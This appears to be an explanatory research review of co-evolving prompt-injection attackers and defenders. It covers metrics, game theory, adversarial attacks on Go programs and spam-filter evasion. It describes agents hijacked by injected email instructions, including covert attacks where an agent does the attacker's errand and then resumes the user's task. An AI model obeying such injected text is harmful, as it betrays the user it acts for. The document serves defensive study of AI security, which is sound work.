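# Co-evolving prompt injection attackers and defenders, and whether the defences generalize

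## Prompt injection, training against an attacker, and what generalizing means

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is given to read as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates the two. The problem became serious when companies turned chatbots into agents, programs in which a model reads email and web pages, calls software tools and acts on a person's behalf.

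Developers now defend against prompt injection partly with adversarial training, which means training the model on attacks made to defeat it. Increasingly, a second model writes those attacks and gets better at it as the first model improves. The method is in production use. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model whose injections OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6. Whether a defence built this way also stops new attacks that people invent is a separate question and is harder to measure.

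### Direct and indirect injection

A prompt injection is direct if the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect if the attacker hides it in material that the model reads while it works. In a direct injection, a user might try to talk a model into revealing a PIN that its developer told it never to reveal. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions", so an attacker can plant text where the model is likely to retrieve it, without ever using the chat. They showed that the attack worked on Bing's GPT-4 chat.

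OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The inbox contains an attacker's email with an instruction to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. The agent comes across the email during the task, treats the instruction as binding, and sends the letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker does not need to pick a victim, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarizes one of those inboxes.

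Refusing the request doesn't solve indirect prompt injection, unlike the better-known jailbreak. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful, so the model can decline. Under indirect injection, as *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains, the user's request is innocent and the agent has to read the contaminated material to fulfil it. If the attacker's email also contained the dates of the user's holiday, the agent would need to use the dates and ignore the instruction in the next line. Ordinary email also contains many instructions ("please send me the slides by Friday"), so an agent that halted at each one would be useless as an assistant.

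### One round of training

The resignation letter can serve as a training exercise. The developer sets up a simulated inbox, a user request, a goal for the attacker (getting the letter sent) and one place where the attacker may write, here the body of a single email. The attacker, itself a language model, writes an injection there. In the version that Wallace and colleagues use, the attacker may first test drafts on the defender and revise them based on what the defender did, but only the final draft counts. A validity check gives zero reward to any draft that breaks the rules, for example by altering something no outsider could reach. The defender then carries out the user's request with the doctored email in the inbox. Finally, a checker tests whether the letter went out and whether the out-of-office reply exists.

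The attacker earns 1 if the letter went out and 0 if it did not. For the defender, He and colleagues use a product:

defender's reward = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the defender completed the user's task, and A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's task, so there are four possible outcomes.

| What the defender did | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the reply, sent no letter | 0 | 1 |
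| Sent the letter, wrote no reply | 1 | 0 |
| Did both | 1 | 0 |
| Did neither | 0 | 0 |

A defender that freezes gets no reward, so the reward does not favour freezing. But a defender that obeys the attacker gets the same score, although the two failures need different corrections. He and colleagues suspect that this coarse scoring is one reason the defenders they trained on it lost some of their ability on ordinary tasks.

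Both models then change by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In a common variant the attacker writes a group of candidates for the same task, and the algorithm compares each candidate's reward with the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two candidates out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes text like the successes more probable and text like the failures less probable. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the attacker learns nothing from that group. The same arithmetic applies to a defender trained this way.

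A fixed set of attacks stops being useful for training once the defender resists all of them, because its rewards are then all equal and give it no signal to learn from. Wallace and colleagues add that collections of human-written or logged attacks are small, so models overfit to the patterns in them. Co-evolution, in which attacker and defender both change in response to each other, is meant to keep producing attacks that the defender fails to resist. When one trick stops earning reward, training pushes the attacker towards others.

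In a halfway arrangement, He and colleagues trained an attacker against an unchanging copy of the model, saved every injection that worked, and then trained the defender on them. This yields thousands of attacks, far more than people could write by hand. But the attacker is still frozen while the defender trains, so the attacks exploit weaknesses the model had before hardening, and no one searches for those that hardening leaves or creates.

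### Measuring a defence

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual measures and provides a test environment with 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking accounts. It also has 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present, and utility under attack is the share it completes when one is. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Ordinary code scores the results by comparing the simulated accounts before and after, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model used as a judge.

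When measuring utility under attack, Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the agent finished the user's task without doing anything for the attacker, whereas He and colleagues count every case in which the agent finished the user's task. The difference matters for covert attacks like those investigated in *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), where the agent carries out the attacker's task and then returns to the user's. Under the looser definition, such an episode counts as a success for both sides.

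An agent that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of zero, but its utility is also zero. Real defences can have a milder version of this problem. *CT0* (2026) tested several guards (filters placed around an agent) on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. Without a guard, the attacker succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked episodes, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when no attack was present. One guard model cut the attacker's successes to 4, but the agent then completed only 13 of the 32 tasks. Another cut them to 2, and the agent completed 22. A simple pattern-matching filter stopped every attack and would rank first by ASR alone, but the agent behind it finished only 18 of 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 for the unguarded agent.

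A model can also have a low ASR because it lacks capability. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often fail to complete the attacker's task even when they follow the injected instructions. *Will the User Ever Know?* therefore compares each model's utility under attack with its own benign utility rather than with other models.

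### Repeated attempts

An ASR of 4% sounds low. An attacker who can send email can usually send more than one, though. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.04 and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. For the same defence, the ASR per attempt can therefore differ greatly from the ASR per scenario (the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works), and an ASR reported without the number of attempts is hard to interpret.

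The formula is only a reference point, because real attempts are rarely independent or equally likely to succeed. Suppose every attempt succeeds in one of 25 scenarios and no attempt succeeds in the other 24. The average ASR per attempt is 4%, and the ASR per scenario is still 4% after 50 attempts. Actual results lie between this extreme and the formula. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, without extended reasoning, in 14 computer-use scenarios with 200 attempts at each, and 3.57% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded in every scenario, but attacks succeeded in only 4 of the 14. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the ASR for an older model was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent and equally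 likely to succeed, the ASR would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

Human attackers show the same unevenness. In the contest behind *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the teams that eventually beat a given defence needed, on average, between 89 and 506 submissions before their first success, depending on the defence. If every submission had the same chance of success, the spread would be about as large as the average, but for the defence with an average of 89 it was ±426. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses the pattern at scale in jailbreaking experiments, where the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If every attempt on every case had the same chance of success, it would shrink exponentially, which is far faster. The last few resistant cases therefore take many more attempts to break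 than a single fixed chance would predict.

The formula can also come out too high if the attempts are near-copies of one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a figure for N attempts means something only if the attempts really differ. Submitting the same text fifty times to a filter that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the formula can come out too low. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test on Google's Gemini 2.0 that made small random changes to the spelling and capitals of a failed injection, kept the best version at each step and continued for 100 steps. Later attempts did better because they built on earlier ones, and ASR rose eightfold.

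A long run of failed attacks needs the same caution. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, remarked that 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach. By a standard statistical rule, if 6,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.05%, but only for further attempts of the same kind.

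### Steps of novelty

So the kind of attempt matters at least as much as the number of attempts. A test of a hardened agent can differ from the agent's training in six ways, listed roughly from the smallest difference to the largest.

1. New wording: the attacker, the task and the trick are familiar, and only the phrasing has changed.
2. New task or tool: a familiar kind of injection turns up in an unfamiliar place, such as a calendar entry when the training used email.
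3. New strategy from the same attacker. A strategy is the way an injection redirects the model. He and colleagues describe one that pretends the user's task is already finished and another that dresses the attacker's errand up as routine workflow data. Ten thousand rewordings of the former contain no example of the latter.
4. A different automated attacker: a model or search procedure that had no part in the training. It may use static attacks, written in advance, or adaptive ones, which it revises in response to how this particular defence behaves.
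5. Replayed human attacks: stored injections that people wrote against earlier systems.
6. Live human attacks: people working against the very defence under test.

A defence can protect much better against an identical attack than against a similar one. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) examines players who attack one another's defences and revise their own after a breach. After a revision, the success rate of the exact text that had got through fell by 47.4 percentage points relative to other attacks. The fall was 37.8 points for attacks in the same family under a strict measure of similarity, and 16.5 points under a looser one. These defences came from players' revisions, not adversarial training, but the results show how quickly protection can weaken as attacks become less similar to the original.

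*AgentDyn* (2026) evaluates Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection using hand-designed attacks, on new tasks that are more changeable than AgentDojo's. The ASR was 9.0%, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo, and utility was 53.4%, compared with roughly 80%. AgentDyn's attacks also differ from AgentDojo's, so these results cannot be attributed to the new tasks alone.

Replayed human attacks can make a model look more secure than live ones would. The security firm Gray Swan builds a benchmark from its public contests, and Anthropic reports that models the contestants attacked directly usually score worse on it than models they didn't, because people tailor their attacks to their target. In one of those contests, according to Dziemian (2026) of Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded against all 13.

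The order reflects how much each test shares with the training, which is not quite the same as how hard the test is. A person may paste in an old trick that any hardened model resists, and an automated search with hundreds of tries may be a harder test than a stored attack written by a person.

### A general rule or an opponent's habits

One of two competing expectations about these steps is that sustained pressure from an attacker teaches the defender a general rule. A defender that only memorized tricks would keep losing to an attacker that invents new ones, while a defender that learned that instructions found in data carry no authority would resist them all. OpenAI's stated aim is for its agents to learn to "ignore adversarial instructions and stay aligned with the user's intent".

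The other expectation is that the defender learns to recognise the particular attackers it trains against. Training rewards it for beating them, so it can rely on any cue that identifies their attacks, even one unrelated to authority. Automated attackers can produce many such cues, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends towards mode collapse, settling on a few strategies and repeating them in new words. He and colleagues found this in two leading systems, and Wallace and colleagues often saw it in early runs with a single defender. Makers of spam filters and malware detectors have also long faced opponents who change their methods once a filter has learned them.

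Low ASR against the training attacker, or against rewordings of its attacks, is equally consistent with the defender having learned the rule or only habits. Telling these apart requires a test that removes the cues the defender might rely on. If it has learned the rule, ASR should stay low against unfamiliar strategies and human attackers, with no loss of utility. If it has learned habits, it should overfit to the attacker population (all the attackers and attacks it met in training), meaning that ASR is low against that population and much higher against everyone else.

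## What theory and games predict about training against an evolving opponent

Game theory offers a precise way to state the difference between a defence that works against everyone and a defence that works against its training opponents. Let L(D, a) be the probability that defender D carries out the attacker's goal when it meets attack a. A developer who wants security against everyone is looking for the defender with the least bad worst case:

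minimize over defenders D: the maximum of L(D, a) over all possible attacks a

Nobody can compute that maximum, because the possible attacks include every text that anyone might write. Adversarial training instead draws attacks from the current attacker population and lowers the average loss on them:

minimize over defenders D: the sum of p(a) × L(D, a) over the attacks in the population

Here p(a) is the share of attack a in the population. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the ASR in training is only a lower bound on the worst case. An attack that the population lacks has p(a) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, even if it would succeed every time. Co-evolution is supposed to narrow the gap, because an attacker that keeps moving towards whatever works best pulls the average up towards the maximum. How far it gets depends on how good the attacker is at finding the best attack. (Both formulas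 also need a penalty for leaving the user's task undone.)

Exploitability is the usual measure of how far a player falls short of the ideal. For a defender, it is the loss to the best possible attack, minus the loss that even an ideal defender would suffer:

exploitability(D) = max over a of L(D, a) − min over D′ of max over a of L(D′, a)

A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors is highly exploitable, since paper wins every time, while a player who chooses among the three gestures at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that exploitability can be calculated exactly only in some small games, and that Go has about 10^172 possible states. In a large game, a successful attack establishes a lower bound on exploitability, but a failed search for attacks doesn't establish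 an upper bound.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player at equilibrium has zero exploitability, meaning no opponent can push its payoff below the equilibrium value. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives a safety guarantee from such an equilibrium. In its game, a scoring model rates each prompt and response between −1 and 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. The attacker is rewarded for low scores and the defender for high ones. At equilibrium, no prompt gets a response that scores below 0. If one did, the attacker would send it, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

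The guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, which is what a developer wants. But the proof assumes equilibrium, which training may never reach, and "safe" means only rated safe by the scoring model. The guarantee also depends on how the game is scored. Under He and colleagues' product reward, no outcome scores below 0, so "no score below 0" would be true even of a defender that obeyed every injection.

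### How an arms race goes wrong

Co-evolution had an early success outside security. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, searched for short sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Simulated evolution, with random lists of numbers as tests, found a network that sorted 16 numbers in 65 steps. After the first few generations, nearly all the surviving networks passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases and scored a point for every case the network failed to sort. The best network found this way had 61 steps, one more than the best then known.

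Hillis could test whether a sorting network was correct. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort anything, so 2^16 = 65,536 tests are enough to check a 16-number network. Developers of AI agents have no equivalent test, because no finite list of injections can establish whether an agent is secure. Without an outside check, each side's score depends on which opponent it faces, and a run can go wrong while its scores look good. The next three tables use invented numbers to show how this can happen.

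Cycling happens when each defence beats one attack and opens the door to another. The entries are the attacker's chance of success.

| Defender guards mainly against | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the defender guards against A, the attacker switches to B. When the defender learns to guard against B, the attacker moves to C, and once the defender guards against C, A works again. Each side improved against its current opponent at every step, yet both are back where they started. Each of these defenders has an exploitability of 0.5 because some attack always beats it, while a defender that picked among the three defences at random would limit every attack to an expected payoff of 0.5. Cycling requires a trade-off in which guarding against B weakens the guard against A, so it stops if one model can hold all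 three defences at once.

Forgetting requires no trade-off.

| Defender | Old attack succeeds | New attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old attack | 1% | 60% |
| Then trained on the new attack alone | 45% | 1% |
| Trained on both | 1% | 1% |

The bottom row shows that one defender can resist both attacks. In the middle row, the defender's resistance to the old attack fades only because the attacker has stopped using it, so training no longer rewards that resistance. Attackers outside the training run have no reason to stop using it, and anyone can paste in an injection from two years ago.

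Disengagement sets in when one side wins everything.

| Defender | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attack D, which the attacker never tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Defender 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

When every reward in training is equal, neither side learns anything, and training cannot favour Defender 1 over Defender 2. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) demonstrates the problem in a simple game. Two populations of 25 strings, each 100 bits long, compete over which string contains more ones. When mutation treated both populations alike, the competition drove both to the maximum of 100. When mutation instead turned changed bits into ones 75% of the time in one population and 25% in the other, the favoured population pulled so far ahead that the contests no longer showed which strings in either population were better. From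 then on, only mutation shaped the populations, pulling the favoured one towards 75 ones and the other towards 25.

A developer who watches only the current ASR will have trouble telling these failures from progress. An ASR that hovers around 30% for weeks could mean that both sides are improving at the same pace or that both keep returning to earlier strategies. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, compare the newest population with the oldest one in memory by their results against all stored opponents. They store whole generations instead of only each generation's champion, because champions reveal little about the rest of the population.

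### Remembering old opponents and preparing for new ones

The obvious way to prevent forgetting is to keep old opponents. Rosin and Belew introduced the hall of fame in 1997: the best member of each generation goes into an archive, and later generations have to beat the archived members as well as their current opponents. The archive grows with every generation, so later versions prune it, for instance by keeping only unique members that no other member beats on every count. A hall of fame can stop forgetting, and it makes cycling harder because defenders still face old attacks, but it can't contain an attack that no past attacker found.

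Disengagement calls for opponents of the right difficulty. In a method by Ficici and Pollack from 1998, a test earns its reward by being easy for one "friendly" population of models and hard for a hostile one, which steers it away from the impossible as well as the trivial. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) takes its inspiration from natural parasites, and rewards an attacker for less than total victory. If x is the attacker's share of wins relative to the best in its population, and v is a setting between 0.5 and 1, its fitness is

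f = 2x/v − x²/v²

At v = 1, more wins always mean more reward. At v = 0.5, an attacker with x = 0.5 gets the full reward of 1, and one with x = 1 gets 0. This seems to help in evolving sorting networks, but it is an awkward fit for security, where developers most need to see the attack that always works.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a more systematic scheme. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it for games in general. Applied to attackers and defenders, it would run as follows:

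1. Start with one attacker and one defender.
2. Play every attacker against every defender and record the results in a payoff table.
3. From the table, work out a mix of attackers and a mix of defenders, for instance the mixes that form a Nash equilibrium of the table.
4. Train a new defender against the mix of attackers, and a new attacker against the mix of defenders.
5. Add both to the table and repeat.

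The mix chosen in step 3 determines the training method. If all the weight goes on the latest opponent, training is an ordinary arms race, with its risk of cycling. Equal weight on all past opponents gives an older method called fictitious play. Equilibrium weights give the double oracle algorithm. It is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of the full game if there are two players, finitely many strategies and a perfect best response at every step. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, it has to list every strategy in the game first.

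There are far too many possible injections to list, and reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses. If the new attacker in step 4 fails to find a weakness in the current defenders, the table stops changing, just as it would if the defenders were secure. Lanctot and colleagues also warn that a player trained only against equilibrium mixes may do badly in situations that those mixes never produce, so they make every stored opponent appear with some minimum probability. Evolutionary methods have even fewer guarantees. Benford and Lehre give conditions under which a co-evolutionary algorithm reliably keeps an equilibrium once it has found one, which is a weaker result than showing that it will find one. Researchers are still publishing variants of PSRO, such as *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

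Lanctot and colleagues also measured how badly players overfit to whoever they trained with. They ran the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired players from different runs. If T is the average reward of pairs that trained together and S is the average for pairs from separate runs, then

proportional loss = (T − S) / T

One of their games was laser tag, in which two players with a limited field of view score points by hitting each other with a beam. On a small map, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 points on average, while mixed pairs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a map where players could see less, the loss was 71.7%. The players' training runs differed only in the random seed. In an apple-gathering game where players had little need to react to each other, the loss was only 0.3%. A parallel version of PSRO cut the laser-tag losses to 5.5%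 and 15.0%, but it also reduced the reward players earned with their own training partners by about 7%.

The score adds up both players' points, so it measures how well a pair performs together, not how safe one side is. The design would still carry over to prompt injection fairly easily. A developer could train several attacker–defender pairs from different seeds and test each defender against the other runs' attackers. If a defender did much worse against those attackers than against its own, that would be clear evidence of overfitting. Similar results would be weaker evidence against overfitting, because attackers trained with the same recipe are likely to use similar attacks.

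The same experimenters found a trade-off between worst-case and average performance in a simplified form of poker. An algorithm based on fictitious play was less exploitable than PSRO, but PSRO's players won more against a fixed set of weaker opponents.

### Six attack strategies

A defence that looks excellent in training can perform poorly in use. For example, suppose there are six attack strategies, and the training attacker has settled on three of them while human attackers use all six.

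| Strategy | Share of training attacks | Share of human attacks | Chance that the defender fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 6 | 0% | 10% | 50% |

The ASR per attempt in training is 1%. Against the human mix it is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50% = 20.6%.

In this example, training on one new strategy lowers the human ASR more than training on any number of new wordings of strategies 1 to 3. Even if ten million further attacks using those three strategies cut the defender's failure rate on them from 1% to zero, the human ASR would still be 20%. If training also covers strategy 4, and the defender's failure rate on it drops to 1%, the human ASR falls to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%.

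A general bound lies behind this. The total variation distance between two mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. In the example it is half of 40 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 10 + 10 percentage points, or 0.5. If no single loss can exceed 1, then

loss against humans ≤ loss in training + total variation distance

The bound holds because the extra loss can come only from strategies that humans use more than the training attacker does. Those excess shares add up to the total variation distance, and at worst the defender fails on every attack in them. The bound here is 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51, or 51%. The actual figure is only 20.6%, because the defender resists half of the unfamiliar attacks and because part of the distance comes from strategy 3, which it handles well. Evening out the training mix to a third for each of strategies 1 to 3 would lower the distance to 0.4 without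 changing the human ASR. The distance can't fall below 0.4 however those three strategies are mixed, because 40% of human attacks use strategies absent from training.

The example's most important omission is that people adapt. They would notice that strategies 4 to 6 work half the time and stop using the others, which would raise the ASR to 50%. The two mixes would then have nothing in common, so the distance would be 1 and the bound would be useless. Covering strategy 4 halves the ASR for a fixed human mix, but anyone who switches to strategies 5 and 6 still succeeds half the time. People may also invent a seventh strategy.

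The example also assumes that the defender learns nothing about strategy 4 from practice on the first three. A defender that had learned a general rule would rarely fail on any of the six, so the disagreement about whether adversarial training generalizes is about the last three numbers in the right-hand column. And the example takes the division into six strategies for granted. Experiments on Go programs showed that this can be a serious mistake.

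### Go programs and their adversaries

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it in 2022. It had learned by playing against itself and played far better than any human. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The attackers trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo and rewarded it for winning. Their program could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to a position, but had no access to the network's weights.

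The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. The experimenters added a hard-coded rule about passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then ran the attack again on the patched program and got a completely different adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

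The adversary beats KataGo, which beats human amateurs, but the adversary plays Go so badly that the amateurs beat it. The three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even though KataGo is superhuman. Self-play had not removed KataGo's weakness, presumably because a program playing copies of itself never met an opponent that exploited it.

One of the experimenters, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Others have since beaten several more Go programs the same way. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before their program found it. Human attackers can therefore learn strategies from automated ones, and they may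 need only a few examples.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network at 32 visits. After further training against the hardened networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

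In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary that won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. It did not use rings, but got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and of newer ring attacks to the training. Another ring adversary then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

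These defences were trained on collected positions, which is closer to training on a fixed set of attacks than to training against an evolving opponent. Tseng and colleagues also ran a nine-round arms race. In each round, they first trained KataGo on a mix of 18% games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82% self-play, then trained the adversary against the hardened KataGo. Afterwards they played every adversary against every version of KataGo, much as Bader-Natal and Pollack recommend.

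There was little sign of forgetting. With at least 16 visits, each KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues put this down to the training data, which still included games from all the previous rounds and so did the job of a hall of fame. The final KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had seen. But new attacks still got through:

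| Opponent of the final KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last adversary of the arms race, trained further after KataGo's training ended | 65,536 | 42% |
| New adversary from outside the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| The same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The new adversary had never played any of the intermediate versions, and its training took less than 5% of the computation used for the final KataGo. This is a very clear case of overfitting to the attacker population. Nine rounds of training did give some protection, at least when KataGo had time to search. The new adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original ring adversary had beaten an unhardened KataGo almost every time at that setting.

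In some rounds the adversary did poorly, and a developer who stopped there might have concluded that KataGo was now secure. But the last adversary also beat the versions of KataGo from those rounds. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck. PSRO has the same problem when its best response is weak.

All the adversaries in the arms race, and the new one, captured rings. Human players see this as one strategy with small differences in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and they find each variation about equally easy to defend against. KataGo evidently did not learn it as one strategy. In the six-strategy example, a developer could wrongly count "ring attacks" as covered, because a defender may not generalize across all the attacks that people group together. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer did not help either. A Go program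 built that way lost 78% of its games to a ring adversary at 65,536 visits.

Go should be an easy case for defenders, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and a program loses nothing in principle by becoming harder to exploit. An agent that becomes more suspicious of its email, by contrast, may get less work done. But the Go adversaries could query their victim's network and play against it without limit, and most people who attack a deployed agent can do neither. The results don't show that adversarial training must fail for language models, which may generalize better from one attack to the next than KataGo did.

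Tseng and colleagues see some reason for optimism. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and in their arms race the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap if someone found a faster way to produce varied ones, and that PSRO might discover strategies like the ring attack on its own and train the defender to resist them.

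## What happened to spam filters

The record of attackers and defenders adapting to each other is much longer for email spam than for Go, and the spammers were people with money at stake. Spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor and Fingal, 2007) still described spam filtering at Google as a success for machine learning. Gmail caught the overwhelming majority of spam, and users rarely felt the need to check the spam folder for good mail. But Google didn't achieve this by training one filter that then kept working.

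### Good words

The most popular early filter was naive Bayes, which counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent pieces of evidence. It starts from the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio for each word in the message:

odds of spam = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × the product, over the words, of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)

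Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds of spam are 1. "Free" occurs in 40% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 8. "Meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 1/20. If "free" is the only one of these words in a message, the odds are 8, or an 89% probability. If the spammer adds "meeting", the odds drop to 8 × 1/20 = 0.4, or a 29% probability, and the message probably gets through with its sales pitch intact.

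In a good-word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to get a message past a filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before May 2004, using messages from the first week of that May as targets. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but picks the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. An attacker with no access to the filter could choose words that were far more common in news articles or online discussions than in a sample of spam. It took about 112 such words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 149 to get it past the maximum entropy filter. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers already used them.

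An attacker who could send test messages needed far fewer words, 29 for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy, but finding them took over 60,000 test messages. A quicker search used only 3,000 to 4,300 test messages, but the attacker then needed 59 words for naive Bayes and 20 for maximum entropy. When nobody was attacking, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms, but it was easier to beat with test messages.

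Retraining can turn a good word into a bad one. If spammers add "meeting" until it occurs in 30% of spam, its ratio becomes 30/20 = 1.5. The message with both words then has odds of 12, or a 92% probability of spam. Lowd and Meek tested this by adding good words to the spam in 5,000 messages and retraining the filters with extra weight on those messages. They then attacked another 5,000 messages with words from the same lists.

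| Filter | How the attacker found the words | Fall in blocked spam before retraining | Fall after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Quick search | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Naive Bayes | Long search | 87.2% | −1.4% |
| Maximum entropy | Quick search | 99.8% | −0.3% |
| Maximum entropy | Long search | 99.9% | 0.2% |

A negative number means the retrained filter blocked slightly more spam than the original did before any attack. The recovery is essentially complete, but nobody searched for new good words that would beat the retrained filters, so the result covers only new mixtures of familiar words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that providers can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists of good words.

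### Training against a modelled spammer

A filter might do better if it prepared for the attack. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, built a naive Bayes filter that models the spammer. The modelled spammer knows the original filter exactly and makes the cheapest word changes that get a message through, if they cost less than the gain. When a message arrives, the new filter finds the spam messages that this spammer would have changed into it and adds up their probabilities.

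In one test collection with 481 spam messages, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 when there was no attack. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the filter designed to counter the attack missed 93. When the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms, that filter missed 164 and naive Bayes missed 408. The messages were real, but the attacks were simulated, and the test mail came from the same small collections as the training mail, not from a later period. Lowd and Meek also objected that the modelled spammer knows everything about the original filter and plays optimally, yet doesn't know that the filter has been adjusted in response.

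Dalvi and colleagues then let the spammer and the filter take turns. In each round, the anticipating filter did much better than a naive Bayes filter trained on the previous round's mail. But a naive Bayes filter trained on the current round's altered mail, using the anticipating filter's labels, did about as well as the anticipating filter. So in this experiment, modelling the spammer helped about as much as one more round of retraining.

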